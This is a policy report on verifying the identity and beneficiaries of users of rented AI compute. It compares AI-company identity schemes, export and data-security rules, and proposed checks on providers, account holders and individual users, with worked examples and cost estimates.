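The guidelines set three levels of assurance. The lowest requires some checking of the applicant's details. The middle level requires stronger evidence, but the applicant can still complete it remotely. The highest requires the applicant to attend a supervised session on site and provide a biometric, such as a fingerprint or facial image. According to NIST's summary of the latest revision, a single piece of "superior" evidence, such as a passport with a digitally signed chip, can now be enough for the middle level. The revision also adds protections against deepfakes and against "injection",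 in which an attacker replaces the camera's feed with false video.

Identity proofing happens once, at enrolment. Digital Government Hub's *NIST Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) also lists scales for authentication and federation. Authentication checks whether the person signing in controls the credentials issued at enrolment. In federation, one system relies on another's sign-in, as AWS relies on the drug company's.

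A high rating on one scale does not make up for a low one on another. Strong federation would make the drug company's messages to AWS very hard to forge, but it would not help if the company had hired an impostor. Strong proofing might have caught the North Korean workers who used stolen American identities, but it would have passed Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, whose documents were genuine. None of the three levels of identity proofing establishes nationality, so a service that needs to know a user's citizenship has to ask for it separately.

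### What AI companies ask of individuals

AI developers have gone further than cloud companies in asking for identity documents. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), OpenAI introduced organisation verification in April 2025 as a condition for using some advanced models through its API. Someone at the customer organisation had to show a government-issued ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation at a time.

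OpenAI's current verification process, described in its *API Organization Verification*, can check the business, a person, or both. The business supplies its legal name, address and, if asked, a registration or tax number. The person photographs a physical ID and may have to take a selfie. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences, national identity cards, residence permits and employment authorisation cards, but not company badges. An organisation with hundreds of developers can therefore get access to advanced models using one employee's passport. OpenAI might not learn her nationality, since she could use her driving licence instead.

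Both OpenAI and Anthropic apply stricter rules to models that can help with hacking. OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. Its Blue tier makes certain models less likely to refuse defensive security work, and its Red tier adds specialised models and covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key, a small device that they need to have with them.

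An organisation applies through a representative. The terms attached to OpenAI's application form, *Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui* in its Lithuanian version, allow the customer to give access only to its own personnel. They also make the customer responsible for everything done with its approved credentials, which include specific user IDs that OpenAI has approved. According to the form, the applicant should expect a check of their government ID. Persona, an outside identity-checking company, then verifies the business, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. After approval, the customer's administrator turns on access for the approved users. Red customers must use single sign-on, so their staff sign in through the organisation's own identity system.

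The published steps do not include a document check for each employee, so an employee of an approved company may get the stronger tier without proving their identity to OpenAI. A freelance researcher has to prove hers even to get the weaker tier. This makes sense if OpenAI trusts the company to know its staff and answer for them, but it gives little protection if the company has hired an impostor.

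Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a similar scheme with three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access, which covers offensive testing, and Specialized Access, which covers high-risk tests of systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access with the US government. Applicants, whether individuals or people applying for an organisation, need a physical photo ID and may have to take a selfie. Persona collects and holds the images, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

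Once Anthropic approves an organisation, it leaves the choice of users largely to the organisation's administrator but limits their number. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users and Specialized Access up to 25. If an organisation using the developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until the number of users is back within the limit. At these two tiers, the administrator may add only members of the team named in the application. The organisation must also attest that it carries out background checks. Anthropic asks in-house teams for the leader's name and an approximate headcount, so it does not seem to receive a full list of members in advance.

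| Scheme | Who shows ID | Who chooses the other users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | The person who verifies the organisation, if OpenAI asks for ID | The organisation |
| Daybreak, individual | The user | Nobody; access is personal |
| Daybreak, organisation | The person who applies | The organisation, from approved users |
| Anthropic cyber programme, individual | The user | Nobody; access is personal |
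| Anthropic cyber programme, organisation | The person who applies | The organisation, within any limit on numbers |

Anthropic has also acted on shared credentials. The two higher tiers require customers to turn off API keys, the passwords that programs use, and Defense Access will stop allowing them on 15 December 2026. Anthropic recommends that programs get short-lived credentials through the organisation's identity system, so a stolen credential soon stops working. Each credential still belongs to a program, so the organisation has to record which employee is responsible for it.

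Anthropic also considers who benefits from the work. By default, customers may use the cyber programme only for their own security, and a firm that wants to use it for clients needs separate approval for each service. In a managed service, for example, the firm's staff run the model, review its output and give the client only the finished work. A check on the staff would not reveal the client, so Anthropic asks about the service.

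These schemes cover finished models, not rented chips, and they work less well when customers go through an intermediary. Botcrawl reports that when a request comes through a third-party platform, OpenAI has less direct visibility into its user, environment and purpose. Anthropic asks customers who use its models through another company's cloud to link that cloud account to their verified organisation. This identifies the organisation behind the account but not the person making each request.

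### Which checks each party could do

A cloud provider could check the identity documents of everyone with a personal login, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do for individual applicants. It could also require a separate login for each person, a physical security key, and short-lived credentials for programs. On machines where the provider runs the sign-in system, it could then link a job to a person whose identity it had checked. It could also ask for a passport and evidence of permanent residency, but its staff would then have to interpret immigration documents from around the world.

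Usually, only the account holder can say which researcher submitted a job through the scheduler or which engineer is responsible for an automated credential. The account holder also knows which users are employees and which are contractors, when each of them leaves, and why they need access. If it leases a cluster and runs the login system itself, it may be the only party that can identify users.

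Neither the provider nor the client can easily tell whether a contractor has begun running jobs for somebody else. In case B, the provider could establish that the contractor is a Chinese citizen using his own login, and the client could confirm his contract, but neither check would reveal the outside work. The client has a better chance of noticing it, because it can compare the log with the jobs it requested.

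The provider can check some of what an account holder reports against its own sign-in log. If a company lists 12 users, all in Ohio, but 40 people sign in from three continents, the provider has good reason to ask questions. The shell company in case D could pass this test, because its hired Americans would appear in both its staff list and the provider's log.

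## Should a check turn on nationality, location or on whose behalf the work is done?

A provider or account holder that knows who its users are still has to decide which of them to stop. It could judge a user by nationality, location, employer or who will receive the result.

To compare these tests, suppose the aim is to keep companies and governments in arms-embargoed countries from getting large amounts of computing power or the models trained with it. A good test would pass the engineer in case A, who works only for her American employer, and stop the shell company in case D if the firm behind it is Chinese. It would pass the contractor in case B while he works for his American client but stop him once he runs jobs for a Chinese one. In case C, the result should depend on whether the collaborator's institution gets the model and where that institution is.

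| Test | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Stops her, wrongly | Stops him, but would pass an American in the same job | Stops an Iranian in Toronto; passes a Canadian in Beijing | Passes the hired Americans, wrongly |
| Location | Passes her, rightly | Stops him, whoever the client is | Stops anyone in Beijing; passes anyone in Toronto | Passes staff in Ohio, wrongly |
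| Employer or headquarters | Passes her, rightly | Passes a freelancer; stops an employee of a Shanghai agency | Stops an employee of a Beijing university | Stops it if somebody traces the owner |
| Beneficiary | Passes her, rightly | Passes him until he works for a Chinese client | Stops him if a Beijing university gets the model | Stops it if somebody discovers the client |

### Nationality

The deemed-export rule assumes that knowledge travels with people. A foreign engineer who learns to make a controlled sensor in Seattle can take the method home without customs detecting it. Her government may also press her to share it. The preamble to a Justice Department rule, *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025), notes that Chinese law lets intelligence agencies form "cooperative relationships" with individuals, in China and abroad,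 and give them tasks. An engineer with parents in Shanghai might find such a request hard to refuse.

Some scientists do take knowledge home. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) traced the affiliations on 2.3 million papers. By 2018, the number of junior Chinese-origin scientists moving back from the United States to China each year was four to five times its 2005–2010 level, and in most fields it kept rising. But those who returned were a very small share of the group. About 87 percent of Chinese students who earn American doctorates in science and engineering have stayed in the United States, so a nationality test would mostly stop people who are not leaving.

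A nationality check would also miss Americans. Minh Phuong Ngoc Vong, who let a man in Shenyang do his programming job, was an American citizen with a genuine passport. The preamble mentions another "U.S. person", who pleaded guilty in August 2024. He had collected information for Chinese intelligence, some of it about his employer, a major telecommunications company.

An imperfect test can reasonably be used to decide whom to examine more closely if the examination is quick and addresses the actual danger. But a deemed-export licence takes weeks, and running a job on a GPU does not teach someone how to build one. She might take the trained model, or gain valuable experience of running a job across thousands of chips, but a colleague who has never started a training job may be able to copy the model just as easily.

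### Effects on research and recruitment

No published study appears to have measured how a nationality check on computing affects research. The nearest evidence comes from two American campaigns that began in 2018. The Justice Department's China Initiative aimed to stop Chinese economic espionage, and NIH asked universities to investigate scientists who had not disclosed foreign funding. Both mainly affected people with Chinese ties or origins, though neither applied a formal nationality test. By Xie and colleagues' count, the China Initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and led to criminal charges against two dozen.

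*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared 35,140 US-based life scientists who had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries. After 2018, the output of scientists with co-authors in China fell by about 2 percent relative to the others, and citations of their papers fell by about 10 percent. The gap appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, and the declines were larger for scientists of Asian heritage.

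Funding fell as well. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 similar scientists who had worked only with other countries. The scientists with Chinese co-authors later received 17.5 percent less federal money a year than the others. By the end of 2021, 8 percent of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5 percent of the others. Many changed topics, which reduced the loss for some, but not for scientists of Asian descent, those early in their careers or those in the most sensitive fields.

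Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, compared the online CVs of ethnically Chinese students, whom they identified by name, with those of other students. Between 2016 and 2019, the ethnically Chinese students became 15 percent less likely to enter an American PhD programme, and those who did enter became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. More of them went to other English-speaking countries. The results held for ethnically Chinese students who were not from China, so a check limited to Chinese citizens might put off other people too.

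Surveys give larger numbers but are less reliable. Of the 1,304 Chinese-origin researchers who answered Xie and colleagues' online questionnaire, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States and 61 percent had thought about leaving. Xie and colleagues warn that their sample probably exaggerates the harm. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suspects, based on limited data, that a larger share of talented Chinese AI researchers now stay in China from the start.

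It is harder to tell whether the scrutiny held China back. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) estimate that the China Initiative cut yearly citations by 6 percent for researchers in China who had worked with Americans, compared with those who had worked with Europeans. Flynn and colleagues counted papers instead of citations and found no significant drop among China-based scientists who had relied on American work.

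The scrutiny does not seem to have driven researchers out of sensitive fields in particular. Wagner (2026) reports in *The Securitization of Science* that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell by 3 to 6 percentage points in fields such as computer science and engineering, but by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. These figures are descriptive, and the share fell partly because China's purely domestic output grew fast.

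Showing a passport once is much milder than facing a federal investigation, so an identity check should do less damage than these campaigns did. A licence requirement would be more of a deterrent, because an engineer who had to wait about two months to use her employer's chips might well prefer a job in Toronto.

### What employers may ask

Employers would do much of the checking under a nationality test, and American law limits how they can do it. Under the Immigration and Nationality Act, they generally may not hire, fire or recruit on the basis of citizenship, immigration status or national origin, according to the Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024). An employer may limit a job by citizenship or immigration status if a law, regulation, government contract or executive order requires it, but the EAR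 contain no hiring requirements. A chip company therefore should not advertise a job as open only to US citizens just because the work involves controlled designs.

The employer may still ask whether a worker is a US person under export law if the job involves controlled items. It should explain why it is asking and keep this check separate from Form I-9, the record of permission to work. Workers choose which documents to show for that form, and many choose ones that do not reveal their citizenship. An employer breaks the law if it demands more documents for the form because of a worker's citizenship or immigration status, so it can't easily use the form to collect nationality data.

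General Motors combined the two checks. Until at least 2021 it made green-card holders show a foreign passport as a condition of employment, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM Settles Immigration-Based Discrimination Claims for $365,000* (2023). Green-card holders are US persons under export law, so they did not need a licence. The company paid a $365,000 civil penalty. According to the law firm Pillsbury, it also had to retrain staff, revise its policies and accept monitoring. Pillsbury describes the case as the latest of several.

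If BIS required a licence for any foreign person who used more than a set amount of rented compute, the employer in case A could ask its engineer about her status, because her job involves the chips. It could not safely ask every applicant the same question, or use the rule to justify recruiting only citizens. The Justice Department's guidance covers only one statute, and other federal, state and local laws may restrict employers further.

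### Location

A location test addresses the worry about state pressure better than a nationality test, because a government can search, arrest or threaten anyone inside its borders, whatever passport they hold. The Chinese authorities could demand a password from an American contractor in Shanghai as well as from a Chinese one. Ordinary export law already applies a location test to a controlled file opened in Shanghai.

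Users can evade a location check by hiding where they are, as the North Korean workers did with laptops in Arizona. A network address can also mislead about users who hide nothing. If the engineer in case A logged in while visiting her parents in Beijing for two weeks, blocking that session might be a sensible precaution, but the visit would not make her a Chinese user for the rest of the year.

Checking where a person lives, rather than where each connection comes from, avoids the second problem and reduces the first. An honest employer usually knows where its staff live because it has to pay them and handle their taxes. Checking residence doesn't help in case D, where the people running the jobs really do live in Ohio.

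### Employer, headquarters and the data-security rule

The headquarters test in BIS's chip rules makes sense because a trained model normally belongs to the company whose staff trained it, regardless of their nationality or location. But owners can use other people to conceal their identity, and an employee can have a second employer.

The Justice Department combined residence and employer in its January 2025 rule on personal data. The rule restricts deals that would give six "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) access to bulk data about Americans. The restrictions also apply to "covered persons", whom the department's *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data* defines as follows.

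- A foreign organisation is covered if it is set up under the law of a country of concern or has its principal place of business there.
- A foreign organisation is also covered if countries of concern or other covered persons own 50 percent or more of it, directly or indirectly, alone or together.
- A foreign individual is covered if he lives primarily in a country of concern.
- A foreign individual is also covered if he is an employee or contractor of such a country or of a covered organisation.

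The Attorney General can also designate anyone, including an American, who is under the control of a country of concern or acts for one.

The regulation, as reproduced in CustomsMobile's *United States person or U.S. person*, counts anyone physically in the United States as a US person, so the engineer in case A passes. A Chinese citizen living in Germany also passes, unless she works for a covered organisation. The Justice Department writes in the preamble that the definition "follows risk, not race, nationality, or ethnicity". This is nearly true, but nationality still matters in some cases. An American citizen living in Shanghai remains a US person, while his Chinese neighbour is covered.

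A Treasury regulation, also a national-security rule, classifies the same engineer in Seattle the opposite way. The definition reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Person of a country of concern* includes any citizen or permanent resident of such a country who is neither a US citizen nor a US permanent resident, wherever that person lives.

The data rule does not prohibit employing a covered person. Suppose the drug company's training data include health records of more than 10,000 Americans and none of the exemptions for clinical research applies. The engineer in Seattle can work on the records freely, but the contractor in Shanghai can have access only if the company meets federal security requirements, which include limiting, masking or encrypting the data. This treatment seems fair because it reduces what anyone could force him to hand over and lets him keep his job.

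The collaborator in case C may be outside the rule even if he lives in Beijing, because the rule covers only certain transactions that involve payment or something else of value. In case D, an American company is not a covered person even if its owner is. In one of the rule's examples, an investor living in Venezuela is covered, but the American technology company he half owns is not unless the Attorney General designates it. The company is not allowed to pass the data on to him, but a shell company set up to deceive would presumably do so anyway.

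Companies objected that they could not always find out who owned a foreign firm, and one pointed out that China had cut off foreign access to corporate databases. The Justice Department replied that sanctions law already requires similar searches. It also noted that a company needs to check only its own customers, vendors, employees and investors, and is liable only for what it knew or reasonably should have known.

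Another commenter described a Japanese national who owns a Chinese company. That company owns half of an Australian company, which hires a Canadian contractor. The Justice Department confirmed that the contractor would be covered, because China can pressure the Chinese company and that company can direct the Australian one. The reasoning is coherent, but a compute rule that treated this contractor like an employee of a Chinese state laboratory would require a lot of effort to address a small risk.

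### Japan's test of foreign influence

Japan has dealt with the problem of residents who also work for an employer abroad. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, its export law requires a licence to give controlled technology to a "non-resident", but a foreigner who works at an office in Japan or has stayed for six months counts as a resident. A Japanese university could therefore give a professor controlled technology without a licence, even if the professor also worked for a university abroad.

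Since 1 May 2022, Japan has treated some residents as non-residents because of their foreign ties. The export handbook of its Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) describes three categories of such residents.

1. The person has an employment contract, or a similar one, with a foreign company, university or government, and must follow its orders or owes it a manager's duty of care. There is an exception if the person also works for a Japanese organisation and the foreign employer has agreed that the Japanese one's orders come first. There is another if the two employers belong to the same corporate group, meaning that one holds at least half of the other's voting rights.
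2. The person receives, or has been promised, money or other significant benefits from a foreign government worth at least 25 percent of their annual income.
3. The person acts in Japan on the instructions or at the request of a foreign government.

The categories also apply to Japanese citizens. A Japanese professor with a second post in Beijing can fall into the first category, while a Chinese professor with no outside ties falls into none. A student on a foreign government scholarship can fall into the second. METI's *Request for Your Cooperation for Compliance with the Regulations* (2021) adds that people in these categories are not necessarily a security concern.

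Japan's METI takes a narrower view of state pressure than the Justice Department. A person whose home country could legally order them to help its intelligence services falls into the third category only once that country gives an instruction or makes a request. The Justice Department refused to exempt ethical covered persons because their governments could still coerce them. Japan's approach is fairer to individuals, but it depends on learning about instructions that both the person and the government would keep secret.

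The checks are light. New employees declare whether they fall into the first or second category and must report later changes. The employer need not verify the declaration, and it is not at fault if an employee lies, unless it has other information pointing to a foreign tie. For the third category, the employer acts only if a contract clearly reveals the tie or METI sends a warning. The system mainly identifies people who answer honestly. This is still useful, because a professor with two employers may never have thought of the second post as an export problem.

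An American employer could ask everyone who uses a large cluster similar questions about outside jobs and foreign government money. Because the questions do not depend on citizenship, they would probably raise fewer discrimination problems than a request for passports. The engineer in case A would pass unless she also had, say, a paid post at a university in Beijing. But the questions might miss the contractor in case B even after he took on a Chinese client, because the first category covers only work that resembles employment. The shell company's staff in Ohio would also pass, because METI does not count employees of a foreign company's domestic subsidiary as working for the foreign company.

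### The beneficiary

A check based on who will receive the result comes closest to the concern, which is who ends up with the model. The answer does not change if the shell company hires Americans, rents in Virginia or puts a friend's name on the shares. The check also distinguishes the contractor's work for his American client from his work for a Chinese one, even though his passport, desk and login are the same for both.

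Checking on whose behalf the work is done is difficult because no log shows the beneficiary, and the account holder who knows the answer may lie. But a false answer can be made an offence, and investigators can ask about the funding that a large training run needs. If a small company in Ohio with no products and one overseas customer spends more than $1 million a month on rented chips, an investigator can ask where the money comes from and where the finished model goes. To hide the beneficiary, a shell company would have to invent a business as well as a list of staff.

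A beneficiary test must be defined carefully for joint research. If the team in case C publishes its model for anyone to download, a university in Beijing benefits, but so does everyone else. Counting that as work for a Chinese institution would cover most open research. A narrower test would count the work only if the institution gets the model before other people do, or gets something the team does not publish.

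The test also would not stop theft. If the engineer in case A secretly copied her employer's model for a company in Shenzhen, the test would not detect it, because the employer would have truthfully named itself as the beneficiary when the job began.

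## Which duties could reach individual users, and who would carry them?

No single party is well placed to determine who will benefit from a computing job. The table lists five designs, from lightest to heaviest, that divide this work differently among the provider, the account holder and the government. American law does not yet require any of them for cloud accounts in general.

| Design | Who acts | When | On what information | What follows a breach |
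|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account-holder check | The provider | Before it supplies compute above a threshold | The organisation's papers, owners, funding and stated purpose | The provider suspends the account; the government fines a provider that did not check |
| Flow-down duty | The account holder | Before it gives someone a login, and when their work changes | Staff records and the user's own declarations | The account holder loses the service or pays damages or a fine |
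| Register of users | The account holder, with an outside auditor | Before a large job starts, with regular updates | Names, employers, logins and the beneficiary of each project | Fines for missing entries; prosecution for deliberate lies |
| Provider check | The provider or an identity-checking firm it hires | Before a user's first large job | A photo ID matched to a live face, with further documents if the test needs them | The provider locks the user out; the government fines a provider that let in unchecked users |
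| User licence | The government, on the account holder's application | Before a particular user's first large job | The user's nationality, background and project | Civil or criminal penalties, as for an unlicensed export |

### A closer look at the account holder

Much of the thinking about customer checks for AI compute goes back to Egan and Heim's 2023 paper, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, though Microsoft had already called for something similar. Egan and Heim suggested checking only customers whose total computation would reach the amount used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, so they could see a customer approaching the threshold. They would set alerts at, say, 50 and 80 percent, and end access at 100 percent if the customer had not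 passed the check.

The threshold in BIS's November rule is much lower. At $2 per chip per hour, 760 H100s cost about $13 million a year, so a customer just above the threshold would need almost four years to spend $50 million, although the same money now buys more computation. But a limit on total computation would eventually apply to a customer who rented too few chips to reach BIS's threshold and kept them for years.

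Egan and Heim wanted the provider to record the birth date, nationality, home address and government ID number of the customer's beneficial owners and "key personnel". They did not define the second term and probably meant executives, but a regulator could interpret it to include the engineer who runs the largest training job. Even this proposal might therefore reach a few users.

BIS's 2024 proposal adopted a version of the account-holder check for foreign customers. *Governing Through the Cloud*, which Egan and Heim wrote with six others, recommended extending the check to American customers who use compute on the scale of the most advanced models. That extension matters in case D because the shell company is American.

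A thorough check is most likely to succeed in case D. *Governing Through the Cloud* borrows "enhanced due diligence" from banking, where a bank may commission an intelligence report on a risky customer's owners. Egan and Heim suggest that providers consider reporting a customer to the government if its funding is unclear or it exchanges large amounts of data with a country of concern. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which covers chip sales, mentions another warning sign, orders that do not match the buyer's stated needs. The shell company might show all three warning signs.

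The provider would not examine the users in cases A, B and C. This is the right result for the engineer in case A. But the provider would probably miss the contractor's second client in case B, and in case C it would have to rely on the American university to disclose that a university in Beijing was to receive the model.

Foreign firms could also divide their work among several shell companies, each below the threshold. Bank customers did much the same when banks had to report transactions above $10,000. To detect this, Egan and Heim suggest that providers compare customers, perhaps with a cryptographic method that reveals which names two lists share without revealing the rest. American competition law may restrict such exchanges, so they asked the government for guidance. Comparing names would not link two shells that have different names and different owners on paper, but a shared bank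 account or address might reveal the connection.

Providers also need a reason to comply. Egan and Heim note that American regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston that year.

### Making the account holder answer for its users

A flow-down duty would draw on what the account holder knows about its own people. The drug company, for example, would confirm where each user of large amounts of compute lives, who employs them and whether they work for anyone else. It would also state who will benefit from each large project. If an agency supplied a contractor, the company would have to get the same assurances from the agency.

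A provider could introduce this duty by changing its contracts. Latham & Watkins has advised companies to consider contract terms that address problematic end users and uses, in case Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act. But a provider has little commercial reason to drop a good customer over a missing form, so a purely contractual duty might rarely be enforced. A regulation could let the government inspect the account holder's records and prosecute false statements.

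The employer in case A would confirm that its engineer works only for the company, and she could start at once. In case B, the client would ask the contractor about other clients and require him to report new ones. An honest contractor would then have to stop using the account for outside work, and the client might still catch a dishonest one by checking its logs. The university in case C would have to decide who may admit outsiders, and the professor would have to register her collaborator instead of lending him her password. She might find this annoying, but the university would know that he was a user.

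It is hard to decide how much the account holder should be liable for. If it were liable for every prohibited user, however carefully it had checked, its safest course would be to keep all foreigners off its clusters. Anthropic reacted similarly to Lutnick's order by cutting off everyone. An account holder liable only for failing to collect a form would collect the form and look no further. A middle option, used in the Justice Department's data rule, is liability for what the account holder knew or reasonably should have known, but this would still leave a small company unsure how many questions to ask.

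The duty would do little about the shell company in case D, because its managers would sign whatever the provider sent them. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes comparing customers' declarations with technical signs of what their machines are doing, such as power use and traffic between chips. In the research it cites, software could distinguish ten kinds of AI job with 95 percent accuracy. At that rate, a provider that examined 10,000 large jobs a year would misclassify about 500, and customers might disguise their work. The method could expose a company that claimed to run a finished model while training a new one, but it could not show that the new model was for a firm in Shenzhen.

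People inside the shell company might know more. Egan and Heim suggest paying rewards to employees who report violations. One of the hired Americans in Ohio could notice that every instruction came from abroad and that nobody in the office ever used the finished model.

### A register open to audit

A register would require the account holder to keep a record of its users that an outsider could check. The register would list everyone able to start jobs above a compute threshold, with their employer, country of residence and login. It would also name a person responsible for each automated credential and a beneficiary for each large project. The provider would tell the account holder when its use crossed the threshold, and could refuse to start a large job until the register existed.

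The account holder could keep the register and show it only to an auditor or regulator. This would answer part of the privacy objection. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests a similar arrangement for providers' records, in which regulators could get general figures on request, but details would stay confidential unless an investigation needed them. A central government register would be easier to search, but a spy who broke into it would learn which engineers run the largest AI projects, and so whom to recruit or threaten.

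The register would have one line each for the engineer in case A and the contractor in case B. An auditor could ask why the contractor's login had started a job that matched none of his client's projects. In case C, the register would name the collaborator's institution and record whether it was to receive the model early. The shell company might list its staff accurately and lie only about the beneficiary. Prosecutors could use that lie if someone discovered it.

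Random audits would be slow to find the shell. If auditors visited 20 of 200 registered account holders each year, the chance of visiting the shell would be 10 percent in any year and about 27 percent over three years. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares its approach to selective tax audits, in which suspicious behaviour can prompt an inspection. Auditors would probably reach the shell sooner if they started with new companies that had few customers and large bills.

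### BIS's authorisation for data centres

BIS has combined advance approval, reporting and inspection for foreign data centres, though not for account holders. Under its Validated End User programme, BIS approves a foreign buyer in advance, and American suppliers can then ship to it without a separate licence for each order. BIS extended the programme to data centres in October 2024 and set out the terms in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024).

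An applicant had to describe its policies on employees' "physical and logical access", meaning who could enter the data centre and who could log in to its systems. It also had to submit a personnel security plan, a list of current and potential customers and, if it ran a cloud, its process for managing tenants' identities and access. Its government had to give the United States assurances about safe use. Once approved, the operator had to admit American inspectors and report twice a year on its customers and what they used the compute for. BIS could suspend or revoke the authorisation.

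The operator did not have to list its tenants' engineers, but BIS could attach conditions about individuals. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*, these could include blocking access for certain people who worked for entities or countries "of concern", or for anyone who worked for a party on the Entity List. The published text leaves open whether "access" means entering the building, using the operator's systems or signing in to a tenant's account. If it includes tenants' accounts, the operator would need its tenants to screen their own users, which amounts to a flow-down duty.

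BIS expected about ten applications. Inspections and half-yearly reports are practical for ten operators, but each operator could have many tenants, and extending these duties to thousands of account holders would be much harder.

It is unclear what remains of the authorisation. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 updated the authorisation and set basic security duties to begin a year later. The Diffusion Rule would also have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, but the government never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule rescinded most of it. The November rule also amends the part of the EAR that contains the authorisation, but neither the summary by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions the authorisation.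 The 2024 version may therefore have survived without the 2025 additions, but BIS would need to confirm this.

If the authorisation has survived, it could now be more useful, because the November rule added licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. The 2024 version was open to data centres in any country that needed a licence for advanced chips, except those under an arms embargo. But an approved operator in Malaysia apparently could not use the chips to supply Chinese companies above the November threshold, because the authorisation forbids activities described in part 744 of the EAR, where BIS put the new control.

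### Checks by the provider

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* comes closest to proposing that providers verify each user, although its "users" may be companies. It also proposes that providers screen users against sanctions lists, including those of the US Treasury and the United Nations. *Governing Through the Cloud* likewise describes identity verification as establishing that "a customer and/or user" is genuine. It says that cutting off particular users is highly feasible, but warns that customers can fake much of the information providers hold.

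The main advantage of a provider check is that it does not rely on the account holder to identify its own staff. It might catch someone whom an honest employer had unknowingly hired under a stolen name. It would also discourage the professor in case C from sharing her password if every sign-in required a physical key. But it would not reveal the contractor's second client in case B or stop the shell company's American staff in case D. The engineer in case A would also pass, unless the government told the provider to stop people by nationality.

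Users would have to give identity documents to a provider they did not choose. The provider could reduce the privacy risk by hiring an identity-checking firm and keeping only the result, as Anthropic does with the images for its cybersecurity programme. But the firm would then hold a valuable collection of passport and face images. Privacy law also differs between countries, so *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends standard requirements across jurisdictions.

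Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who care most about privacy could move to foreign providers with lighter rules. Checking each user would make this more likely than checking only the account holder. A German company might agree to prove its ownership to an American provider but refuse to make 150 employees submit their passports. A very large customer could also buy its own chips, which is one reason Egan and Heim thought checks might eventually have to cover companies' internal use.

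The United States could limit such moves by persuading other countries to adopt the same checks. Egan and Heim suggested that it could, as a last resort, withhold chips from countries that refused. That threat is more credible while foreign providers depend on American chips, but it could encourage them to look for other suppliers.

### A worked example

The number of checks depends mostly on the compute threshold that triggers them. In an example with invented account and user numbers, a provider with 10,000 business accounts averaging 50 users each would need 500,000 checks to cover everyone. If it checked only the users of accounts that rented at least 760 H100s at once, and 200 accounts averaging 150 users did so, it would need 30,000.

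The table prices each check at $39, BIS's estimate per account under its 2024 proposal. The last column assumes that chips rent for $2 an hour.

| Threshold (H100s at once) | Accounts covered | Average users per account | Checks | Cost | Most an account below the threshold could spend in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 50 | 500,000 | $19.5 million | Not applicable |
| 100 | 1,000 | 80 | 80,000 | $3.1 million | $144,000 |
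| 760 | 200 | 150 | 30,000 | $1.2 million | $1.1 million |
| 5,000 | 20 | 400 | 8,000 | $0.3 million | $7.2 million |

Raising the threshold from 760 to 5,000 chips would save the provider less than $900,000, but it would leave 180 accounts unchecked, each able to spend up to $7.2 million a month. A cluster like INF Tech's in Indonesia, equal to about 5,750 H100s, would only just exceed the higher threshold. Lowering the threshold to 100 chips would add 50,000 checks and cost about $2 million more. Most of the extra accounts would be too small to train a leading model, but one might belong to a weapons laboratory that needed only a few hundred chips.

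If a fifth of users were replaced each year, the provider would also need 6,000 new checks a year at the 760-chip threshold and 100,000 with no threshold. The price of $39 may be too high for an automated comparison of a selfie with a passport, and too low for establishing permanent residency in several countries. It leaves out users' time and the cost of wrongly locking someone out. If account holders did the checking for a register, they would have to check the same number of people, but as employers they would already have much of the information.

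Customer checks can become expensive, as they have in finance. By one estimate cited by Egan and Heim, American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expected checks on compute customers to cost much less because few customers would come near their threshold, but they were counting companies, not the people within them.

At the 20 minutes per account that BIS allowed, 30,000 checks would take 10,000 hours. With the same staff time, the provider could spend 50 hours investigating each of the 200 account holders. That would be much more likely to expose the shell company in case D, though it would not find an impostor on an honest company's payroll.

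### Licences for particular users

Under a licensing system, the government would decide whether a particular user could start work. BIS would need to issue a rule, and would probably need the authority that the Remote Access Security Act would grant. The House passed that bill by 369 votes to 22.

The volume of applications would be a problem. If a fifth of the 30,000 users in the example were foreign persons who needed licences, one provider's customers would submit 6,000 applications, roughly 20 percent of the number BIS handled for all exports in 2025. Limiting the requirement to citizens of arms-embargoed countries might reduce the total to 1,500 if they made up 5 percent of users. Latham & Watkins advises companies to plan for losing access to cloud resources while an application is pending.

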